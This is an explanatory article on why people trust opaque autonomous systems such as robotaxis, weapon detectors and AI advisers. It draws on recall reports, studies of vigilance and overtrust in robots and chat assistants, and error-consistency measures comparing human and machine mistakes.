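# Trust in opaque autonomous systems, and the errors they make that people would not

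## What an opaque autonomous system is

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides, and then acts or raises an alarm without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, and security cameras whose software alerts a guard when it detects a weapon. Such a system is opaque, or a black box, when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot see the reasons for a given output. Users nearly always lack access to those reasons, and the makers often do too, because most of these systems now depend on machine learning, in which engineers fit a very large set of numbers to examples instead of writing out rules.

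On 21 May 2024 an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, a company that runs driverless cars in several American cities, was driving through an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, to pick up a passenger. Wooden utility poles lined both sides of the alley. They stood at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles, according to The Robot Report. At 11:47 in the morning, according to the crash report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car pulled over and hit a pole at 8 miles an hour. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

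Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the form a manufacturer uses to notify the regulator of a defect. The fault required several conditions at once. The utility pole had to stand within the road, with no hard edge on the car's map between it and the driveable surface. It had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would have steered around. The perception software also had to give it a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much a collision with it would matter. The software had therefore detected the pole but rated it as not much worth avoiding.

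### From sensor to action

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a later version of the company's software, in a sequence typical enough to serve as a general example.

In Waymo's driving system, cameras pick up colour and lettering, lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects, and radar tracks speed and still works in rain or fog. In the next step, called learned perception, a neural network combines these streams into a list of objects, with labels and positions, and "embeddings", strings of numbers that summarise whatever else about the scene has proved useful for driving. A slower network, trained with Google's Gemini model, runs alongside it to handle scenes that call for general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane may be physically clear but the car should turn round or take another route.

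Another network then takes both sets of results, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a trajectory, the path the car is to follow over the next moments. A separate validation layer checks the trajectory, and the car steers and brakes accordingly. As the car moves, the sensors pick up something slightly different, and the loop starts again.

A surveillance system shares the first half of the loop, but its software sends an alert when the network's score for an image passes a threshold. A gun detector at a Maryland school sent such an alert over a bag of crisps. In both kinds of system, an early error can affect later steps. Once the Phoenix pole had a low score, for example, the software could accept a path through it.

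### Weights in place of rules

In early self-driving software, a programmer chose how to represent each object. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the record for a vehicle might hold its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Planning software could then apply written rules to those entries, and when the car made a mistake, an engineer could look for the line of code that caused it.

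A neural network has no such line. It consists of simple units, each of which computes something like

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are incoming numbers, the w's are weights, b is a constant and f is a fixed, simple function. During training the network predicts what the driver in a recorded example did. A wrong prediction produces an error signal, which passes backwards through the network and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough examples the predictions are good. Nobody chose the weights, and nobody chose what the network records about an object either: in a 2024 Waymo research system that Understanding AI discusses, the programmer's list of attributes has given way to an "object vector" whose format the network acquires in training.

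Some driving software now has little written code relative to its learned weights. According to Tesla's release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, version 12 of its driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code with a single neural network. The released code for running Alpamayo 1, the first in Nvidia's Alpamayo family of driving models, comes to 3,462 lines, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). The next version, Alpamayo 1.5, has 8.2 billion weights in its main part and 2.3 billion in the part that generates actions, according to Nvidia.

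Companies differ in how much readable structure they keep between sensor input and driving output. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building networks that go from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo keeps intermediate outputs such as the object list, so an engineer who knows what was in the street can check whether the system detected it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that decisions in a pure end-to-end network are hard to understand. It therefore considers Waymo's validation layer, which tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, indispensable. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument because it sets a higher standard for newer rivals. The validation layer also relies on AI, so it reduces the opacity but doesn't eliminate it.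 Understanding AI suspects that the companies differ less than either side admits, because Waymo also trains its whole network end to end and Wayve's own diagram includes a separate safety component.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A system may be called a "black box" for several reasons, which have different remedies. The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the usual division in 2016. A system may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the person looking at it lacks the training to read it, or because of how machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful.

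Secrecy is the easiest kind of opacity to recognise, and disclosure would remove it. The recall form for the Phoenix crash lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". When another Waymo drove along light-rail tracks in the same city and its passenger jumped out, the company offered no explanation, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks*, and outsiders could only guess that recent construction had made the car's map out of date. Waymo's engineers may well know the cause in both cases. They knew enough about the crash with the pole to have new software in every affected car within two weeks.

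It would not help a passenger who cannot read code. That passenger lacks the expertise, and can study or, more plausibly, ask someone qualified.

Scale is the hardest source of opacity to remove. Alpamayo shows its effect separately from secrecy and lack of expertise, because NVIDIA lets anyone download the weights, including those of the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and plenty of people have the expertise to study them. Yet a person reading the 10.5 billion weights of version 1.5 at one per second, without sleep, would need more than 330 years. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adds that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, so a full review could be out of date before anyone finished it.

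A network is hard to understand mainly because a single weight does not stand for anything, and less because there are so many weights, which a computer can get through in moments. A written program might contain the word "pole", but a network's response to poles is spread over a great many weights, which also take part in its response to trees, signposts and people. An investigator with full access can feed in the images from the alley, follow every multiplication and arrive at exactly the low score that the car computed, and still not know whether a pole of another colour, or one standing a metre to the left, would have scored any better. To find out, the investigator has to test those cases or find a way to translate the arithmetic into terms a person can use.

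Wood and Rebera conclude that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque "in principle" as well as in practice. Their argument supports a weaker claim, because they count a system as opaque in principle when nobody *yet* knows the mathematics that governs it, and that can change as methods improve. Producing an explanation does not make a system transparent either. Alpamayo 2 Super, a model of about 34 billion weights, generates a plain-language account along with each trajectory, and The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* contrasts it with a black box for that reason. But the model's large reasoning network and smaller action network both consist of learned weights. Separate evidence is needed to show that the account is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the trajectory.

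### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do what one needs in a situation of risk. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. A person can easily have either without the other. A traveller stranded at midnight may take a driverless taxi while distrusting it, and another may think the taxis safe but prefer to walk.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the person. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) treats trustworthiness as a matter of designing systems that behave safely and securely, and trust as a matter of whether people accept them. An advertising campaign can raise trust in a system without changing how trustworthy it is.

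Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a defect its cars had until April 2026. On faster roads, a car that detected a flooded lane might slow down but not stop. A passenger who relaxed as the car approached high water, because fifty earlier rides in dry weather had gone smoothly, would have trusted it too much. Someone who watches a clip of the Phoenix crash and therefore insists on driving themselves across town on a dry evening trusts the car too little, since by Waymo's figures its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers in the places where it operates. The right level of trust depends on the conditions, and opacity makes it hard to find. As Wood and Rebera point out, users may not know which mistakes are possible, and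 so cannot tell where to be careful.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output against other evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. Wood and Rebera imagine a detector that marks an unarmed man as a threat. A human reviewer looks at the footage, finds no weapon, and dismisses the alert. If the same detector is part of a weapon that fires without approval, people may be unable to stop it. The first case assumes a reviewer who gives the footage more weight than the flag. A reviewer with automation bias sees a gun in the same footage, or stops watching the screen when the detector stays silent. Wood and Rebera list this bias among the reasons a person in the loop may fail to provide control.

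### Non-human errors

A non-human error is a mistake on a case that nearly every attentive person would get right with a comparable view. Hitting the pole in Phoenix qualifies because the pole was large and fixed, and the vehicle was moving in daylight at little more than jogging speed.

People also drive into poles when they reverse without looking or look at a phone. These lapses do not make the pole a hard case, because the same driver would have avoided it by paying attention. This is why the definition refers to an attentive person. A lapse also affects one driver at one moment, whereas the Phoenix fault was present in all 672 recalled cars, in software and maps going back to March 2022. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), which is mainly about language models, says that human errors vary with fatigue and distraction and cluster at the edges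 of a person's knowledge, while AI errors come at seemingly random times and with undiminished confidence. The pole fault was less random, since after the crash, though not before, Waymo could state precisely the four conditions that produced it.

Hard cases also have to be set aside, because people get them wrong too. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo met floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. This was a serious mistake, but human drivers also make it. The National Weather Service's *Turn Around Don't Drown* reports that more than half of flood-related drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into hazardous water, and the National Weather Service (2018) put flood deaths at roughly 100 a year, about half of them involving a motor vehicle. These figures leave out drivers who turned back, so they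 do not show that most drivers misjudge floods, but enough do to make it doubtful that "nearly every attentive person" would have avoided the mistake.

During one storm in Austin, Texas, Waymo cars made one kind of error that people also make and one that they rarely would. Futurism's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* describes a Waymo that stopped before a small pool of water and blocked a lane while other traffic went round it. At least two more drove into a flooded stretch elsewhere in the city and stopped in the water. Human drivers enter floodwater every year, but hardly any would stop for a small puddle, which was much the less dangerous mistake. Other incidents are harder to classify, such as robotaxis passing stopped school buses, because people do that too.

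The definition does not concern how often a system errs. Suppose a person and a machine each judge 1,000 road scenes. The person gets 50 wrong through tiredness or haste. The machine gets only 10 wrong, but any attentive person would have judged those 10 correctly, so all of its errors are non-human. A second machine that got 200 scenes wrong, all in fog where people would also misjudge them, would make no non-human errors but would be much less accurate than the first.

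## Why people hand decisions to systems they cannot inspect

### The human alternative

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to pay attention, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and in 1948 he published the first systematic experiments on it. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35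 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to be especially attentive. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Watchers may miss signals because they become worse at telling them from the background, or because they become more reluctant to report anything doubtful, in which case their false alarms fall along with their detections. They may also miss signals because they look away or start thinking about something else.

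Extra screens can make people worse at detecting signals. When one researcher asked people to monitor three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Other researchers had people watch 6 to 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, but the volunteers still missed signals. In a two-hour air-traffic test by the US Federal Aviation Administration, 52 people watched 16 targets on a screen and took longer to notice changes as the session went on.

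Suppose a city has 1,000 security cameras, and a guard can watch ten of them for half an hour before needing a half-hour rest. The city needs 200 guards on duty at any moment, or 600 a day in eight-hour shifts, and most of them will see nothing of interest. Software doesn't get tired, and it runs the same calculation on every frame throughout the night.

Automation removes only some of the need to keep watch. A guard who only answers alerts has an easier job, but anyone who has to notice what the software missed is doing Mackworth's vigilance task again. The signals are also rarer than before, and people are worse at detecting rare signals than frequent ones.

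Some decisions must be made faster than a person could approve them. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so if a remote operator took three seconds to approve each use of the brakes, the car would travel more than 50 metres before it began to slow. Armed forces also delegate to keep people out of danger. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and unmanned trucks behind it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. They also describe an American programme for cheap autonomous drones that would fly ahead of crewed fighter jets, so that the air force could take greater risks and accept the loss of some drones.

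### Performance, process and purpose

These are all reasons to want a machine, but they apply equally to one that anybody could inspect. To accept an opaque machine, people need some other ground for trusting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, sorts the possible grounds into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it has done it so far. Process is how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether the present use is one they intended.

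The owner of an old mechanical thermostat can know that it has kept the house warm for years, that its makers designed it for houses, and that a metal strip inside it bends as the air warms and breaks a circuit. Knowing about the strip lets the owner predict what the thermostat will do in situations that have never come up. For example, the owner can work out, without trying it, that a hot lamp beside the thermostat will make the heating go off too early.

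A passenger in a driverless taxi can look up the car's crash record and knows that the company built it to carry people through cities. But the passenger has no simple mechanism, like the metal strip, from which to predict the car's behavior. Before the crash in the Phoenix alley, no passenger could have worked out that the software might assign a low damage score to a utility pole at road level.

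When people cannot inspect a system, they make inferences from what they do know about it. Lee and See point out that people may infer how a system works from watching it perform, and estimate how well it will perform from knowing its purpose. A passenger who has seen a self-driving car stop for twenty pedestrians will probably assume that it recognises pedestrians in roughly the way a person does. That assumption is much weaker for a neural network than for a human driver, whose eyesight and habits the passenger largely shares, and it does not prepare the passenger for errors that a person would not make.

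A track record also tends to produce trust that poorly reflects how a system's capability varies. Besides calibration, Lee and See consider the resolution of trust, which is how much it changes when capability changes, and its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. A good safety record over millions of miles is a reason to trust the car in general, but it is little evidence of how the car will handle a particular alley or flooded lane. Trust that rests on a single basis can also be volatile. Lee and See cite research on human relationships in which trust based only on reliability was more fragile than trust based on understanding the other person's motives.

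Much of what people know about a system's performance is second-hand. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job title, and a passenger may extend similar trust to a taxi with an operating permit. Professional experience also matters. In one study that Lee and See describe, pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did.

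People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty automated navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. A trusting temperament does not explain overreliance very well. In one experiment, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while the others detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See call this unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

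### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot that was presented as an emergency guide but had performed badly. The robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and was controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some volunteers it went to the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

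All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it get lost. The researchers also tried other failures on smaller groups. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Only mistakes during the emergency made people question the robot's directions, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

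The groups were small. If 80 percent of people would follow a robot that had just got lost, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in eighteen. Even an 80 percent rate would hardly be reassuring. A more serious doubt is whether the volunteers believed in the fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers themselves raised: participants may have known they were in no danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that following was part of the experiment. The study also had no human guide for comparison.

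The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In terms of the three bases of trust, the sign on its side was information about purpose, and for half the volunteers it outweighed the only information they had about performance. These volunteers may also have reasoned that a robot could be bad at finding meeting rooms but good in a fire. They couldn't tell whether the two abilities were related because they had no access to the robot's process.

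In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants no feedback during the task on whether any answer was correct. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, so it disagreed with the participant half the time regardless of who was right.

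In the first experiment, 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 online participants deferred more often, changing their identification in 67.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as their identifications.

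In principle, the participants could have detected that the advice was random from how often they disagreed with it. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should disagree with a perfect adviser on 28 percent of trials, and with a random one on 50 percent. But the participants did not know their own accuracy, and each did only 12 trials. Six disagreements instead of three or four are easy to put down to one's own mistakes.

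The robot's appearance had little effect on its influence. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same figure on a screen. Online, people changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that answered in a text box. Participants rated all the robots as highly intelligent, and those who gave higher ratings deferred more.

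In the first experiment, people who changed their identification had also been less confident at the start, averaging 49 percent against 66 percent for those who kept theirs. Changing did not make them more confident, so they relied on the robot while still unsure that it was right. Their memories of the image were so weak that deferring to a competent adviser would have been reasonable, but they were mistaken to assume the robot was competent. The participants were students and online volunteers, though, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

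### Learning that an adviser is wrong

In four experiments with chat assistants, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people would stop deferring if they were told after each trial who was right (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

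The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assigned answer was correct every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
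|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, participants were easy to persuade because they had been unsure about the last question. The third experiment was a harder test and better controlled. The researchers assigned feedback at random, and the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67 percent of participants gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before, and 21 percent did if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38 percent gave it up if the assistant had been right, and 48 percent did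 if it had been wrong all four times, a difference small enough to be chance.

In the early conversations of the second experiment, participants without feedback switched to the assistant's answer less often when it always argued for false answers than when it always argued for true ones. But this resistance did not grow into a general suspicion of the assistant, and it had disappeared by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

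People tended to trust the AI assistants from the start, whereas a newcomer is usually thought to earn trust by good work. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with the AI in their first conversation, when it had no record, switched to its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a human adviser. A good record left the AI's influence about the same, and a mixed one reduced it.

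Across all conversations in that experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent. This is weaker evidence of a preference for machines than it looks. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, and although 94 percent of those talking to the AI recognised it, those talking to a person could only guess. The AI's messages were also about four times as long, and the human advisers had to argue against their own original answer about half the time, so some of the gap must come from skill at arguing.

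These were chat assistants, which can persuade people through conversation, whereas a robot or an alarm usually just presents its output. Part of the third experiment was closer to that, because some participants got only a single line from the assistant stating the supposed correct answer. Overall, 17 percent of them switched, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. Feedback still mattered in the same way. With feedback, 25 percent followed a hint from an assistant that had been right and 6 percent followed one from an assistant that had been wrong. Without it, the figures were 19 and 16 percent.

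The result may not carry over to physical systems, because the participants had no money at stake and each did all five conversations in one sitting. If it does, the amount of feedback users get should matter a great deal, and this varies widely between systems. A passenger knows at once when a taxi hits a pole, but a guard may never learn that the software missed a gun, because no alert appears on the screen.

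### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, in which people trust a computer less than its accuracy warrants, and in 2019 Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation. The findings are less contradictory than they sound, because aversion showed up most clearly in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while the people who showed appreciation had mostly not seen how it performed. Both findings fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which trust started high and fell once people learned of errors.

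The evacuation experiment seems to be only a partial exception. People followed a robot they had seen get lost, but it had got lost during a different task, and mistakes during the emergency itself did discourage some people from following it. Urgency may also matter, since Georgia Tech notes that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

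People's confidence in their own answers also affects which tendency prevails. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, as in the drone simulation, people who were surer were harder to persuade. Participants in the experiments who reported more knowledge of physics or logic were no better at resisting persuasion in those subjects. Participants who were generally more willing to think hard about problems resisted somewhat better.

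Trust also depends on the kind of decision. People readily accepted a robot's opinion about which symbol an image had contained, which seems like a job for a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants were much warier. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others found the robot's information useful but would not take its advice, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. But what people write about a machine, as in these comments, can differ from what they do. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated the reliability of the assistant that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7, though 61 percent of them had just taken its advice.

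## Measuring whether machines and people make the same mistakes

A person who checks a machine's work can correct only the mistakes they would not make themselves. Accuracy figures don't show how many of those there are. Suppose a person and a model each judge whether 1,000 street images contain a pedestrian, and each gets 900 right. If both got the same 100 images wrong, the person can't correct any of the model's mistakes. If they got different images wrong, with no overlap, the person has the right answer every time the model is wrong.

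### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap, error consistency. It starts from c_obs, the share of images on which two observers are either both right or both wrong. Two observers who are usually right will often agree by luck, so the measure subtracts c_exp, the agreement to expect if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

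c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The score κ (kappa) is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same images, 0 when their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less.

In the pedestrian example, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the person and the model share 10 errors, each is wrong alone on 90 images, and both are right on the other 810. Then c_obs is (10 + 810) / 1,000 = 0.82, which equals c_exp, so κ is 0. If they share 55 errors, each is wrong alone on 45 images, and both are right on 855. Then c_obs is (55 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.91, and κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

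| Errors in common | κ | Model's 100 errors that the person gets right | Share of joint answers that are wrong when the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.11 | 100 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 55 | 0.5 | 45 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 10% |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap. If a model and a person each misjudge 100 of 1,000 images, a κ of 0.5 means their results overlap as much as if the model had copied the person's results on 500 images and judged the other 500 independently. They would share 50 errors in the copied half and 5 by chance in the other half, for a total of 55.

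A high κ does not prove that a machine and a person see in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always produce the same list. A κ near 0 is better evidence that methods differ than a high κ is that they match, provided that the test could realistically have produced a higher value.

### What a checker can catch

At a κ of 0, a person looking at the same images has the right answer for 90 of the model's 100 errors, but at a κ of 0.5 for only 45. These figures are upper limits on how many errors the person could correct, because when the two disagree in the pedestrian example, the model is wrong only half the time, and somebody still has to work out who is right. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show formally that a person and a model do better together only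 if one can identify and correct the other's errors. They also describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting a model that is much better than they are. But they find that the pair can still gain despite automation bias if their errors are sufficiently unrelated.

Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. In the example, when both agree on an answer, it is wrong 1.2 percent of the time if κ is 0, but 6 percent of the time if κ is 0.5. In the second case, a person who treats the machine's agreement as an independent second opinion would underestimate the risk by a factor of five. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, help from a weak machine can leave a person worse off than no help when the person's information overlaps moderately with the machine's.

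Running the same machine twice is a poor substitute for a human checker. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that handle both images and text three times on the same 300 path-following puzzles. Agreement between runs (κ) ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across models. When two runs both failed on a puzzle, they gave the same wrong answer in 42 to 74 percent of cases.

It is also hard to make a model err differently from people by prompting it to. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that language models' errors on prediction tasks were positively correlated with people's. The researchers tried prompts that told the model, for example, to be contrarian or to predict and correct human errors, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. Although the tasks involved predictions rather than judgements about images,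 the results show that machine errors can resemble people's.

### Comparisons on difficult images

The first measurements suggested that machines and people make very different mistakes in recognizing images. Geirhos and colleagues used data from an experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. They compared these answers with those of 16 convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more. Between people and networks, κ was close to 0 for line drawings and for images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks were also less accurate, scoring 54 percent on silhouettes against 75 percent for people, so in 2020 one could still hope that more accurate models would make mistakes more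 like people's.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, compared the mistakes of models and people on images designed to look like nothing in a modern model's training data. They distorted photographs in six ways, such as rebuilding them from small unrelated pictures or covering them in stickers, at five strengths each. Nineteen volunteers saw each image for 2.5 seconds and gave 11,400 answers. The average volunteer was right 47 percent of the time and the best 55 percent, while the best of the 58 models reached 67.5 percent. The overlap between the models' mistakes and people's was low, and about the same as for older models. It was measured with κ, which is 0 when two sets of mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 when they match completely. One figure in the paper gives a range of 0.15 to 0.45, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4.

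Li and colleagues conclude that the models have surpassed people by using methods that people do not. Some direct evidence supports this, since certain models could still identify objects when stickers hid about 92 percent of them, presumably from what remained of the background. The κ values are weaker evidence than they seem. No two volunteers saw the same image, so the experiment did not measure how much people agree with each other. On other image sets, κ between two people is only about 0.43 to 0.49, which would make the most human-like models here nearly as consistent with a person as another person is.

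Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 models with people at similar levels of difficulty. They took 14 sets of distorted images from a public benchmark and rated each distortion by how far it reduced human accuracy from its level on clean images, in units of the normal variation between results on clean images. They left out images so distorted that people were guessing.

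For almost all of the 31 models, one person's failure on an image predicted another person's failure better than it predicted the model's. This is good evidence that those models and people use different features of an image, although the 31 did not include the large commercial systems.

Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, on mildly distorted images, but less human-like on severely distorted ones. The κ of convolutional networks approached 0 when images were very blurred or noisy. Models trained on pictures together with text were the most consistently human-like. Xu and colleagues also looked at which wrong answer each observer gave, which κ does not measure. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level of agreement, so some images lead people and machines to the same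 wrong answer.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including commercial systems, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. People were right 71.9 percent of the time, and the average κ between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those matched the human κ. The other 30 typically reached about 78 percent of it. The table gives a selection of the results.

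| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.2% | 0.471 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |
| MAE | 38.8% | 0.188 |

The more accurate of two models was sometimes much less human-like. This was true of Claude Opus 4.7 compared with Opus 4.6, and of SigLIP compared with CLIP, which are both trained to match pictures with captions. Across all 45 models, however, accuracy and κ had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.38, and the two least accurate models also had the lowest κ. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to human-likeness, but more accurate models are not generally less human-like.

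The four exceptions, all commercial models that handle both language and images, are evidence against the claim that machines must see differently from people. But they may not resemble people much beyond silhouettes. When Opus 4.6 picked the odd one out of three objects, it made the usual human choice 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for always choosing the same position. People also differ from one another, with κ between pairs of the ten observers ranging from 0.15 to 0.81.

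### Noise, ceilings and blur

A few images can change κ substantially. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true κ of 0.5 and found that, after 400 images, the 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. The differences researchers want to measure are often no larger than that. With 80 silhouettes the uncertainty is greater, so the order of the four leading models in the table could easily be due to chance.

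Klein and colleagues then reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 models with people. The gap between humans and machines remained, but every model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been second. It is therefore much safer to claim that those models err differently from people than to claim that one model is more human than another. The researchers recommend that future experiments use at least 1,000 images, with accuracy near 75 percent and no higher than 90.

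When one observer is nearly perfect and the other is not, κ can be low even if their errors overlap as much as possible. Suppose the person still gets 900 of 1,000 images right but the model now gets 990, and all 10 of its errors are among the person's 100. The person gets every image wrong that the model does, so they can catch none of its mistakes. But c_obs is 0.91 and c_exp is 0.892, so κ is only 0.17. The same limit applies in *LAION-C*, where the best model was so much more accurate than the average volunteer that their κ could not have exceeded about 0.6.

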